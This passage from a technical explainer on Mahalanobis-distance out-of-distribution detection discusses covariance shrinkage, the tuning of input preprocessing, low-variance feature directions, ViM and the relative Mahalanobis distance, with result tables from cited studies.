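Here $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/d$ is the average eigenvalue, and every eigenvalue moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward it. In the two-dimensional example, $\alpha = 0.1$ changes the variances from 4 and 0.25 to 3.81 and 0.44. The squared distance of (0, 3) falls from 36 to about 20.6, while that of (3, 0) rises from 2.25 to 2.36. The Ledoit–Wolf method chooses $\alpha$ from the data to minimize the expected squared error of the estimated covariance matrix. *COMBOOD* (2026) instead adds a constant to the diagonal. If the correction is too strong, the distance becomes nearly proportional to Euclidean distance and barely accounts for differences in variance between directions.

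Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) measured the effect in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 768 features, to classify users' requests to a chatbot or voice assistant. The outliers were kinds of request not seen in training. With five examples per class, they compared the pseudo-inverse with both shrinkage at $\alpha = 0.1$ and the energy score.

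| Dataset | Samples for the covariance | AUROC, pseudo-inverse | AUROC, shrinkage | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 broad classes | 15 | 71.4% | 94.9% | 93.4% |
| SNIPS, 5 classes | 25 | 76.6% | 90.2% | 88.9% |
| ROSTD, 12 classes | 60 | 85.1% | 94.4% | 93.9% |
| CLINC150, 150 classes | 750 | 94.3% | 94.8% | 95.0% |

They also checked that the problem came from the covariance and not the features. They kept the ROSTD network trained on 60 examples but computed the covariance from about 30,000. AUROC rose from 85.0% to 98.9%, and most of the gain came from the first 400 samples.

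Results from image networks are similar but harder to interpret. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared detectors on 16 pairs of image sets in *No True State-of-the-Art?* The Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on 12 pairs with all the training data, but on only 3 with a tenth of it. They attribute the decline to the covariance estimate. However, they also trained the network on the smaller set, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.8% to 82.2%, so worse features may explain part of the decline.

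More training data doesn't help if some of it is unrepresentative. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) points out that atypical training features can stretch the covariance toward the outliers and so reduce their distances.

### Why held-out inputs look farther away

Even an invertible covariance fits its own training points too well. The average squared distance of the training features from their class means is exactly $d$, however few samples there are, because the same points determined $\Sigma$. For new points from the same Gaussian, the average is about

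$$\frac{d}{1 - d/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of samples behind the estimate. With 2,000 features this gives about 3,330 for 5,000 samples, 2,220 for 20,000 and 2,080 for 50,000. A threshold set on the training features would therefore reject far too many ordinary inputs.

Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) simulated this effect in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*. They drew training and held-out points from the same 2,000-dimensional Gaussian and found that the held-out points lay clearly farther from the fitted model than the training points did. By their estimate, the model could detect outliers only beyond an unsquared distance of about 62 with 5,000 training points, and about 50 with 20,000. If the covariance were known, a typical point would be at about 45. An estimator designed to resist extreme points widened the gap between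 training and held-out points.

They then added outliers shifted by 8 units and concluded that estimation error hides outliers close to the training data. They measured separation by dividing the difference in average distance between outliers and held-out points by its standard error. This gave 39 with 5,000 samples and 154 with 50,000. Much of this increase comes from the larger test samples, which reduce the standard error. In standard deviations, the separation rose only from about 0.8 to 1.0, and 1.0 is roughly what a perfectly known covariance would give. Most of the overlap in this simulation therefore comes from the 2,000 dimensions rather than from estimation error. Outliers shifted by 32 units were easy to detect at every sample size.

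Estimation error matters much more with fewer samples. In another simulation with 2,000 features, two classes and 1,000 training points per class, the tied covariance was singular and the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC dropped to about 50%. The local outlier factor, which compares how densely points are packed around an input and around its neighbors, stayed above 80%. With 10,000 points per class, the Mahalanobis distance performed almost as well as the local outlier factor.

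These simulations suggest a practical reason to tie the covariance, apart from the link to softmax. With 512 features, a tied covariance estimated from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images raises the average held-out distance only from 512 to about 517. Separate covariances, each estimated from 5,000 images, would raise it to about 570, an increase of nearly two standard deviations. Maciejewski and colleagues confirmed the difference on the 2,048 features of a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10. The gap between training and test distances, again divided by its standard error, averaged 8.8 with a tied covariance and 40.1 with separate ones.

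However, a more stable estimate did not always give a better detector. They compared four distances on this network and on a second convolutional network, a DenseNet-169 trained on CIFAR-100. The diagonal version keeps each feature's variance within a class but ignores correlations between features.

| Training set | Outliers | AUROC, Euclidean | AUROC, diagonal | AUROC, tied | AUROC, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
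| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 93.0% | 86.6% | 91.1% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 78.2% | 85.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 75.2% | 85.9% | 81.8% | 81.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 73.3% | 69.8% | 65.7% | 69.4% |

The tied covariance was never the best of the four, and it was the worst on both near-OOD pairs. On images of random noise, though, both full-covariance versions had a perfect AUROC for both networks. These results come from only one network per training set, so they can't establish a general ranking, but they show that the choice of covariance can change AUROC by ten points.

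### Input preprocessing and the 2018 results

The detector became well known for much better results than these. Lee and colleagues trained a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and used SVHN as outliers. The middle column shows the share of outliers detected, which is 100% minus FPR95.

| Detector | Outliers detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 32.47% | 89.88% |
| ODIN | 86.55% | 96.65% |
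| Mahalanobis distance | 54.51% | 93.92% |
| Mahalanobis distance with input preprocessing | 92.26% | 98.30% |
| The same, combining several layers | 96.42% | 99.14% |

The plain Mahalanobis distance detected many more outliers than softmax but far fewer than ODIN, which includes its own preprocessing. Either adding preprocessing or combining several layers was enough for the distance to outperform ODIN. With several layers and no preprocessing, it detected 91.45% of the outliers.

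Preprocessing changes the image slightly before scoring it. The detector finds the nearest class $\hat{c}$, computes how the squared distance to its mean depends on each pixel, and moves every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that reduces the distance:

$$\hat{x} = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x D_{\hat{c}}(x)\right)$$

It then passes $\hat{x}$ through the network and scores the result. This adds a backward pass and a second forward pass for each image.

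For a small $\varepsilon$, the squared distance falls by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient values. The step helps if it reduces the distance to a class mean more for in-distribution images than for outliers, and in the experiment it evidently did. Lee and colleagues did not explain why it should, as one reviewer pointed out.

### Tuning on outliers

Lee and colleagues chose the preprocessing strength $\varepsilon$ and the layer weights using 1,000 in-distribution images and 1,000 outliers from the same source as the test outliers. They repeated this for each outlier set, so in effect every test had its own detector. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) raise this concern in *Generalized ODIN*, and Zhang and colleagues list the 2018 paper among those whose tuning may have produced overoptimistic results. The same reviewer of the 2018 paper had objected more bluntly that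 if one knows what the outliers look like, the task is just ordinary two-class classification.

The best preprocessing strength depends on the outliers. For a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, Tajwar and colleagues found that $\varepsilon = 0.01$ worked best against SVHN, while no preprocessing worked best against CIFAR-100 and celebrity face photos. Against SVHN, the detector's AUROC was 98.2% with the best strength and 95.1% without preprocessing. Softmax confidence reached 95.0% on the same network, so nearly all of the detector's advantage on SVHN came from tuning the strength.

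Lee and colleagues anticipated the objection and also tuned the method without outliers, using in-distribution images and adversarial examples made from them. Adversarial examples are images altered slightly to make the network misclassify them. The table shows the share of outliers that the full method, with preprocessing and several layers, detected under each kind of tuning. TinyImageNet contains small photographs of objects, and LSUN contains pictures of scenes.

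| ResNet trained on | Outliers | Tuned on outliers | Tuned on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.4% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 97.1% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 91.9% | 41.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 90.9% | 70.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 90.9% | 56.6% |

The reply is convincing for two of the three outlier sets with CIFAR-10, but much less so for CIFAR-100. Still, the method beat softmax confidence in all six cases, and it beat ODIN whenever Lee and colleagues tuned both on adversarial examples. They also say that their method tuned this way outperforms ODIN tuned on real outliers, but this is not true for SVHN, where ODIN tuned on real outliers detected 86.6% of the outliers for the CIFAR-10 network and 62.7% for the CIFAR-100 network.

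Hsu and colleagues proposed choosing $\varepsilon$ from in-distribution images alone. They tried six values, kept the one that made held-out images look most familiar on average, and weighted all layers equally. Most later work has dropped the additions altogether. Müller and Hein describe the Mahalanobis distance as a detector with no settings to tune, computed from the penultimate layer only. In the 2018 CIFAR-10 experiment, the corresponding detector caught 54.51% of the outliers, compared with 96.42% for the detector with the additions.

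## Which directions in feature space reveal outliers?

Written along the eigenvectors $u_i$ of the tied covariance, the squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum of squared deviations $a_i^2$, each divided by the training variance $\lambda_i$ in its direction:

$$D_c = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{a_i^2}{\lambda_i}, \qquad a_i = u_i^\top (f - \mu_c)$$

The eigenvectors are also called principal components, numbered from largest variance to smallest. Because the terms add up, one can compute the distance using only some of them and see which directions separate outliers from familiar inputs.

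### What each direction contributes

The average of $a_i^2$ over the training set is $\lambda_i$ by definition, so each term $a_i^2/\lambda_i$ in the squared Mahalanobis distance averages exactly 1. High-variance directions therefore add no more to the average squared distance than low-variance ones. In a ResNet that Kamoi and Kobayashi trained on CIFAR-10, 9 of the 512 components held about 70% of the variance around the class means. Those nine contribute about 70% of the average squared Euclidean distance, but only 9/512, or 1.8%, of the average squared Mahalanobis distance.

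Averaged over outliers, each direction's term in the squared Mahalanobis distance is their mean squared deviation in that direction divided by the training variance. The large weights on low-variance directions therefore help only if outliers deviate in those directions, which has to be tested by experiment.

### Components that classify and components that detect

Kamoi and Kobayashi first tested which components are needed for classification. They fitted a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to the penultimate features of their CIFAR-10 network. It was 94.1% accurate both with all 512 components and with only the first 9. With components 10 to 512, its accuracy fell to 20.5%, compared with 10% for guessing.

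They describe the choice of nine as arbitrary, but it works because ten class means differ in at most nine independent directions. If the classes are well separated, those directions also have the most variance. In general, the covariance between $C$ class means has rank at most $C-1$, as *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) notes.

They then measured how well the same ranges detect SVHN images. Their partial Mahalanobis distance keeps only the terms for a chosen set of components. The marginal distance in the table uses a single Gaussian fitted without labels.

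| Score | Components | AUROC on SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Class-wise Mahalanobis | all 512 | 93.92% |
| Class-wise Mahalanobis | 1 to 9 | 88.09% |
| Class-wise Mahalanobis | 10 to 512 | 94.05% |
| Marginal Mahalanobis | all 512 | 93.92% |
| Marginal Mahalanobis | 10 to 512 | 93.94% |
| Euclidean distance from the mean | all 512 | 89.33% |

Removing the nine highest-variance components did not hurt the detector's performance. A detector using only those nine did slightly worse than plain Euclidean distance, which depends mostly on them. Kamoi and Kobayashi also found that SVHN features varied more than CIFAR-10 features, even along components with very little training variance.

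The class-wise distance uses components computed after subtracting the class means, whereas the accuracy test used components computed without this step. The 503 components that gave 20.5% accuracy are therefore those in the marginal distance, where they detected SVHN with an AUROC of 93.94%. This difference does not change the conclusion, since these components detected SVHN well despite being nearly useless for classification.

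### A Gaussian without labels

The marginal Mahalanobis distance replaces the class means and the tied covariance with one mean $\mu_0$ and one covariance $\Sigma_0$, both computed from all the training features together:

$$S_0(x) = (f(x) - \mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (f(x) - \mu_0)$$

The marginal detector's AUROC matched the class-wise detector's to two decimal places. This is less surprising given that $\Sigma_0$ is the tied covariance plus the covariance of the class means, which has rank at most nine when there are ten classes. After whitening with the tied covariance, the class-wise and marginal distances can therefore differ in at most nine of the 512 directions.

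A score computed without labels can't measure confidence in any class, yet it worked just as well here. This undermines the idea, suggested by the Mahalanobis detector's link to softmax, that the detector measures classification confidence. Softmax loses the useful information because the term $f^\top \Sigma^{-1} f$, which covers all 512 directions, cancels out. The remaining terms depend on the features only through the few directions in which the class means differ. Labels still matter indirectly, since the network learned its features from them.

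If distance and confidence draw on different information, combining them should help. Kamoi and Kobayashi added ODIN's score to a version of the marginal detector that uses preprocessing and several layers. They tuned on SVHN and tested on other outliers. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, with TinyImageNet as the outliers, AUROC was 68.2% for ODIN, 74.1% for the marginal distance and 86.3% for both. But for a ResNet trained on the same data, adding ODIN lowered AUROC from 85.1% to 70.0%.

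The marginal distance did not always match the class-wise distance in these tests. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, with settings tuned on LSUN, it detected SVHN with an AUROC of 78.8%, compared with 97.9% for the class-wise version. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet, with settings tuned on SVHN, it detected LSUN with an AUROC of 76.7%, compared with 43.4% for the class-wise version. An AUROC of 43.4% is worse than chance, which suggests that much of the difference comes from layer weights that didn't transfer to new outliers. The result without tuning avoids this problem but covers only one network and one far-OOD set.

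### Defects in manufactured objects

Independent evidence comes from industrial inspection. In *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020) used features from EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. For each of 15 kinds of object or surface, they fitted one Gaussian to the features of defect-free images, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance detected scratched, dented or otherwise damaged items. The layer that worked best had 272 features.

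| Components kept | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| All | 96.7% |
| Highest-variance components holding 99% of the variance | 93.4% |
| Highest-variance components holding 95% of the variance | 87.1% |
| Lowest-variance components holding 1% of the variance | 96.1% |
| Lowest-variance components holding 0.01% of the variance | 89.6% |

The components with 1% of the variance did better than those with the other 99%. Even the version in the last row, which uses only about 16 components on average, beat Euclidean distance computed on all the features (82.9%).

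This experiment separates two properties that coincide in the CIFAR-10 network, where the low-variance components are also the ones the classifier doesn't need. EfficientNet had learned to classify ImageNet, but the variance was measured on different images, such as pictures of undamaged screws. Low variance among familiar inputs was therefore enough to make a direction useful for detecting outliers, whatever its role in the original task. *Modality-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Multi-Modal Action Recognition* (2026) applies the same idea to features combined from several kinds of input, computing a Mahalanobis distance on only the lowest-variance components.

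However, variance is only a rough guide to how useful a component is. In *Gaussian Image Anomaly Detection with Greedy Eigencomponent Selection*, Gula and Bertoldo (2023) used the same defect images and selected components one at a time, each time adding the one that raised AUROC most. Sets of 30 to 40 components chosen this way usually did much better than any selection by variance, and for some objects fewer than ten components gave almost perfect detection.

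They deliberately chose the components on the test images to see what was possible. With hundreds of components to choose from and about 115 test images per category, some of the gain must be luck. When they selected components on some defects and tested on others, the gain did not reliably carry over. The best directions depend on the outlier, and choosing by variance is practical because it requires no outliers.

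### ViM and the directions the final layer ignores

Low-variance directions and directions that the final layer ignores are related but not identical. Let $W$ be the matrix whose columns are the class weight vectors $w_c$. The logits are $W^\top f + b$, so adding any vector $v$ with $W^\top v = 0$ to $f$ leaves them unchanged. These vectors form the null space of $W^\top$, which has at least 502 dimensions in a ResNet-18 with ten classes. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the null space was the direction of the second feature.

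*Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020) introduced a score, NuSA, based on how much of the feature vector lies in this null space. In its tests on CIFAR-10, it beat several general-purpose outlier detectors but not nearest-neighbor distance or the local outlier factor. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, replaced the null space with the directions in which the training features have little energy, and combined the result with the logits. ViM stands for virtual-logit matching, and works in three steps:

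1. Shift the features by a fixed vector $o$, chosen so that the logits need no added constants. Find the $D$ directions in which the shifted training features have the most energy, and collect the remaining directions as the columns of a matrix $R$. The residual is the length of the part of the features that lies in those remaining directions:

$$r(x) = \lVert R^\top (f(x) - o) \rVert$$

2. Multiply the residual by a constant $\alpha$, the average largest logit on training images divided by their average residual. The product $\alpha r(x)$ then has the scale of a logit and acts as the logit of an extra "outlier" class.

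3. Apply softmax to all the logits, including the extra one, and use the outlier class's probability as the score:

$$\mathrm{ViM}(x) = \frac{\exp(\alpha\, r(x))}{\sum_c \exp(z_c) + \exp(\alpha\, r(x))}$$

The Virtual-logit Matching (ViM) score ranks inputs exactly as the scaled residual plus the energy score does, $\alpha\, r(x) - \log \sum_c \exp(z_c)$. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, the residual doesn't divide each direction by its variance, and it needs no labels.

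In the two-dimensional example, suppose the training features vary mostly along $f_1$, so the residual is $|f_2|$. If their residual averages 0.5 and their largest logit averages 2, then $\alpha$ is 4. A typical training point at (2, 0.5) has an extra logit of 2 and a score of about 0.5. At (2, 10) the extra logit is 40 and the score is almost 1, so ViM detects an outlier that no output-based score could. At (20, 0), however, the residual is zero and the largest logit is 20, so the score is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ and ViM accepts the point for the same reason energy does.

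Wang and colleagues tested ViM on classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K. The table gives AUROC for BiT, a large ResNet variant. ImageNet-O is unusually hard because its images were selected to fool detectors.

| Score | OpenImages-O | Textures | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 84.77% | 81.09% | 84.47% | 63.59% | 78.48% |
| Residual only | 80.58% | 97.66% | 76.76% | 81.57% | 84.14% |
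| Mahalanobis | 83.10% | 97.33% | 85.70% | 80.37% | 86.62% |
| ViM | 91.54% | 98.92% | 89.30% | 83.87% | 90.91% |

Energy and the residual fail on different outliers. Of the four outlier sets, the residual works very well on Textures but worst on iNaturalist's plants and animals, probably because those images have the smallest average residual (4.65, compared with 8.16 for Textures). Telling similar species apart requires class information, which the residual lacks. ViM, which combines the two scores, beat both on every set, although an output-based score that compares the softmax probabilities with each class's average did better than ViM on iNaturalist, at 92.95%. On a vision transformer, ViM was barely ahead of the Mahalanobis distance, with average AUROCs of 96.23% and 96.02%, and it has not led consistently on more recent networks.

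### Direction-by-direction tests on pretrained networks

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, examined individual directions in a range of large pretrained vision models, with ImageNet-1K as the in-distribution set. For each direction they computed the average term for outliers minus the average term for familiar images:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{\lambda_i}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[a_i^2] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[a_i^2]\right)$$

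They also recomputed FPR95 using only the first $K$ directions, and again using only the last $K$, for increasing values of $K$.

Some models came close to their best FPR95 with only a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of the spectrum. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21K got its best result mainly from low-variance directions, as the CIFAR-10 ResNet had. But its Mahalanobis detector was not strong overall, with an average FPR95 of 53.2% across five outlier sets, so useful low-variance directions don't guarantee good detection.

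Large values of $S_i$ didn't guarantee good detection either. A version of the transformer BEiTv2 fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K had larger separations in many directions than a version fine-tuned on ImageNet-21K, yet detected outliers no better. $S_i$ compares only averages, and a few extreme outliers can raise an average without reducing the overlap near the threshold. FPR95 depends on that overlap. Janiak and colleagues therefore looked for properties of the training features as a whole that predict performance.

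### Why distances can beat output confidence

The most likely explanation for the advantage of feature distances is that a classifier's final layer keeps what separates the training classes and discards much of the rest. Outliers often differ from the training data in the discarded information, which the features still contain. A distance that covers every direction in feature space can detect this difference, but a score computed from the output can't.

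Taken literally, this explanation is incomplete. The vision transformer in the ViM experiments has 768 features and 1,000 logits, so its final layer need not discard any direction, and one could in principle recover the features from the logits. Yet the Mahalanobis distance still had a higher average AUROC than the energy score (96.02% versus 94.90%). In such a network, information is lost when a score reduces all the logits to one number, and the Mahalanobis distance may do better simply because it weights directions differently.

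It is also still a conjecture that outliers in general deviate most, relative to the training variance, in the directions where familiar inputs vary least. Training variance is measured only on familiar inputs, so it doesn't show how outliers behave. Rippel and colleagues suggest that these directions correspond to combinations of features that defective images contain and normal ones don't. This is plausible, but their experiment shows only that the directions are useful for detecting defects, not why. Kang and colleagues found that shifted inputs tend to produce smaller activations, which in some cases is evidence against the conjecture, since smaller activations can mean smaller deviations.

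There is at least one apparent counterexample. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks on photographs without ink marks to tell malignant from benign skin lesions, then tested them on photographs with ink. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. They found that the directions most sensitive to the color of the marks tended to have high training variance (a rank correlation of 0.47), so the Mahalanobis distance gives them little weight.

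Removing the five most color-sensitive directions narrowed the gap between ink colors. This supports the variance explanation less than it seems to, because removing whatever distinguishes two groups of outliers tends to make their scores more alike, whatever the cause. Anthony and colleagues also needed examples of the outliers to find those directions. Near-OOD inputs may pose the opposite problem, in which they differ from in-distribution data in only a few directions and hundreds of low-variance directions add mostly noise.

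## What does the relative Mahalanobis distance correct?

The relative Mahalanobis distance corrects for noise from directions that all the training classes share. Near-OOD inputs often look ordinary in most of these directions, but each direction still adds a random amount to the squared distance. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed subtracting the marginal Mahalanobis distance $S_0$, which uses one Gaussian for all classes:

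$$S_{\text{rel}}(x) = \min_c \left(D_c(x) - S_0(x)\right) = S(x) - S_0(x)$$

The second equality holds because $S_0$ is the same for every class, so the nearest class and the predictions of a nearest-mean classifier stay the same. The detector stores one more mean and one more matrix, computes one more distance, and has no settings to tune. It needs at least two classes, because with only one the two Gaussians coincide and every input scores zero. The method therefore can't help an inspection system trained only on undamaged screws.

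### A ratio of two densities

The log density of a feature vector $f$ is $-\tfrac{1}{2}D_c$ plus a constant under class $c$, and $-\tfrac{1}{2}S_0$ plus another constant under the marginal Gaussian. The two constants differ only through the determinants $|\Sigma|$ and $|\Sigma_0|$ of the covariance matrices, so

$$D_c(x) - S_0(x) = -2\log\frac{p_c(f)}{p_0(f)} + \log\frac{|\Sigma_0|}{|\Sigma|}$$

The last term is the same for every input and class, so it doesn't affect the ranking of the scores, and shifting the threshold by the same amount cancels it. The relative distance therefore ranks inputs by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely the features are under the best-fitting class than under a general model of the training data.

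Ren had used such a ratio in 2019 for generative models, whose raw densities can fail to detect outliers. Subtracting the background also helped when Ren and colleagues replaced both Gaussians with normalizing flows, a more flexible density model. It raised AUROC from 76.10% to 78.34% for CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as outliers, though the Gaussian version did better, at 81.01%.

*A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025) gives the score another interpretation, based on a Dirichlet process mixture. This model has an unlimited number of clusters, and a new point always has some probability of belonging to a cluster with no members yet. If all clusters share one covariance and their means follow a Gaussian, the log-odds that an input belongs to a known class are approximately $-\tfrac{1}{2}S_{\text{rel}}$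 plus a constant. With $C$ equally large classes, the error of this approximation is at most slightly more than $\log C$ if each class has many examples and the class means are spread much more widely than the points within a class. On two CIFAR networks, the AUROCs of the log-odds and $S_{\text{rel}}$ differed by at most 0.01 points.

In this model, the marginal Gaussian describes where the features of a new class would probably fall if the class were similar in kind to the known ones. A near-OOD input fits this description fairly well. A far-OOD input may fit neither Gaussian, and then nothing in the model implies that the ratio should be high or low.

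### An example with 101 directions

Suppose two classes have means of −5 and 5 in one direction and the same mean in each of 100 others. Within each class, every direction has a variance of 1. An outlier lies 3 standard deviations from the nearest class mean in the first direction and looks ordinary in the other 100.

The separating direction adds 9 to the outlier's squared distance, compared with an average of 1 for in-distribution inputs. The other 100 directions add about 100 to both, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200}$, or about 14. The difference of 8 is small compared with this variation, so the AUROC is only about 65%.

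In the 100 shared directions, the marginal Gaussian is the same as the class Gaussians, so subtracting $S_0$ removes those directions' contribution. With real data, small errors in the estimated class means leave a little noise. In the separating direction, the marginal variance is $1 + 25 = 26$. If the outlier is at 8, its relative distance is $9 - 64/26$, or about 6.5. If it is at 2, between the classes, its relative distance is $9 - 4/26$, or about 8.8. Fewer than 1% of in-distribution inputs score as high as either.

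Ren and colleagues ran a larger simulation of the same kind, with one separating direction out of 1,024 and outliers centered 8 standard deviations from the nearest class mean. That offset adds about 64 to an outlier's squared distance, while the total contribution of the shared directions has a standard deviation of about 45. The plain distance had an AUROC of 83.13% and the relative distance 100%.

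Real classes rarely have exactly equal means in any given direction, so the general case matters too. Whiten the features with the tied covariance, put the overall mean at zero, and choose axes along which the class means are uncorrelated. An axis then contributes

$$(t - m_c)^2 - \frac{t^2}{1 + b}$$

to the relative distance, where $t$ is the input's coordinate on that axis, $m_c$ is the mean of class $c$, and $b$ is the variance of the class means. If the class means coincide, $m_c$ and $b$ are both zero and the contribution vanishes. If they differ only slightly, most of it cancels.

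The means of $C$ classes differ in at most $C-1$ independent directions, so the relative distance in a network with 512 features depends on at most 9 directions for CIFAR-10 and at most 99 for CIFAR-100.

### Results on near-OOD inputs

Ren and colleagues checked whether real features behave like the simulation. They trained a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-100 and compared the average contribution of each eigenvector of the tied covariance for CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 test images. CIFAR-10 images had clearly larger contributions in the 120 directions with the most variance and similar contributions in the rest. Keeping only the top 76 directions raised AUROC from about 75% to 79.72%, but they chose 76 by searching on the test outliers. The relative distance reached about 81% without any search.

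They then tested networks trained from scratch, pretrained networks without fine-tuning, and pretrained networks fine-tuned on the in-distribution classes. The genomics task uses 250-letter DNA sequences, with ten classes of bacteria as in-distribution data and 60 other classes as outliers. CLINC consists of chatbot requests. CLIP is an image network trained on pairs of pictures and text. BERT is a language model, and for the genomics task they pretrained it on DNA.

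| Network | In-distribution data (outliers) | AUROC, plain | AUROC, relative | AUROC, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, from scratch | CIFAR-100 (CIFAR-10) | 74.91% | 81.01% | 80.14% |
| Wide ResNet, from scratch | CIFAR-10 (CIFAR-100) | 88.49% | 89.71% | 89.27% |
| Convolutional network, from scratch | Genomics | 53.10% | 68.98% | 66.53% |
| Vision transformer, pretrained only | CIFAR-100 (CIFAR-10) | 67.19% | 79.91% | – |
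| CLIP, pretrained only | CIFAR-100 (CIFAR-10) | 71.40% | 81.83% | – |
| BERT, pretrained only | Genomics | 48.46% | 60.36% | – |
| BERT, pretrained only | CLINC | 75.48% | 91.98% | – |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 (CIFAR-10) | 94.42% | 93.09% | 92.30% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | Genomics | 55.87% | 72.04% | 72.02% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | CLINC | 97.92% | 97.62% | 96.99% |

The relative distance greatly improves on the plain distance wherever the plain distance does badly. Its advantage over softmax confidence is much smaller, between 0.02 and 2.5 points in these tests. So on networks trained from scratch, the correction mostly turns a detector that was worse than softmax into one that is slightly better.

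The gains were largest for pretrained networks without fine-tuning, which have no softmax output for the task. After fine-tuning, the plain distance was slightly better on both CIFAR-100 and CLINC. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes features that don't help distinguish the classes, leaving less noise to subtract.

Genomics is the exception, and there the plain distance got worse as training continued. At step 50,000, the convolutional network's test accuracy was 82.20% and the plain distance's AUROC was 66.19%. By step 500,000, accuracy had risen to 85.71% but AUROC had fallen to 53.10%, barely better than chance. The relative distance improved along with accuracy and then leveled off.

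BERT followed the same pattern during fine-tuning, with the plain distance peaking at 77.49% before falling to 55.87%. That peak is higher than the relative distance's final 72.04%, so the plain distance was a good detector at that stage. But finding the peak requires outliers to test on. Without them, one would normally keep the later, more accurate network, where the plain distance works badly.

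### The cost on far-OOD inputs

These results seem to contradict Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding that directions almost useless for classification can reveal outliers. Subtraction removes a shared direction's contribution to the distance, whether that contribution is noise or signal. It should therefore help when outliers look ordinary in the shared directions and hurt when they look unusual there.

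The two-dimensional example from earlier shows what can go wrong. The classes have means (2, 0) and (−2, 0) and a variance of 1 in each direction, so the marginal variances are 5 and 1.

| Features | Plain distance (squared) | Marginal distance (squared) | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| (2, 10) | 100 | 100.8 | −0.8 |
| (20, 0) | 324 | 80 | 244 |
| (0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |

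The relative distance gives (2, 10) the same score as the class mean, as softmax does, because the second feature doesn't separate the classes. It still detects (20, 0), which softmax, energy and maximum logit miss. It also rejects the origin at a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, whereas the plain distance accepts it.

The marginal distance's performance on its own indicates how much useful signal might be lost by subtracting it. Its AUROC was 93.92% in Kamoi and Kobayashi's test on SVHN. When Ren and colleagues used it alone with CIFAR-100 as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, it scored 52.88%, so it contained almost no useful signal. With the datasets reversed, it scored 83.81%, and subtracting it improved on the plain Mahalanobis distance by only 1.2 points.

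In a larger test, Müller and Hein compared the plain and relative distances on 44 ImageNet classifiers. Averaged over all five outlier sets, the difference was small: FPR95 was 42.5% for the plain distance and 41.8% for the relative one. The differences were much larger when near-OOD and far-OOD sets were considered separately.

| Network | Near-OOD FPR95, plain | Near-OOD FPR95, relative | Far-OOD FPR95, plain | Far-OOD FPR95, relative |
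|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 73.1% | 62.8% | 27.7% | 50.8% |
| SwinV2-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 69.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 20.8% |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained on ImageNet-21K (AugReg) | 44.6% | 48.3% | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Average of 44 networks | 62.5% | 58.8% | 29.1% | 30.5% |

As expected from the argument, ResNet-101 improves by about 10 points on near-OOD inputs and gets worse by 23 on far-OOD ones. Over all five sets, its FPR95 rises from 45.9% to 55.6%. SwinV2-B, a transformer, improves on both groups, while the ViT in the third row gets worse on both. The ViT's features fit the Gaussian model unusually well, and the plain distance already worked well as a detector.

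The relative distance improved near-OOD detection fairly dependably, in 35 of the 44 networks, and far-OOD detection in 24. Far-OOD detection got worse on average, but only because of ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. Averaged over the other 41 networks, it improved very slightly.

The number of features may partly explain why these ResNets lose so much. They have 2,048 features, and the means of 1,000 classes differ in at most 999 directions, so at least 1,049 directions cancel completely. In a vision transformer with 768 features, no direction need cancel completely. But the number of features can't be the whole explanation, because at least 537 of SwinV2-L's 1,536 directions cancel completely, yet its FPR95 on far-OOD inputs fell from 23.5% to 20.0%.

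Subtraction does not always hurt far-OOD detection when it removes most of the directions. Linderman and colleagues tested ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-1K.

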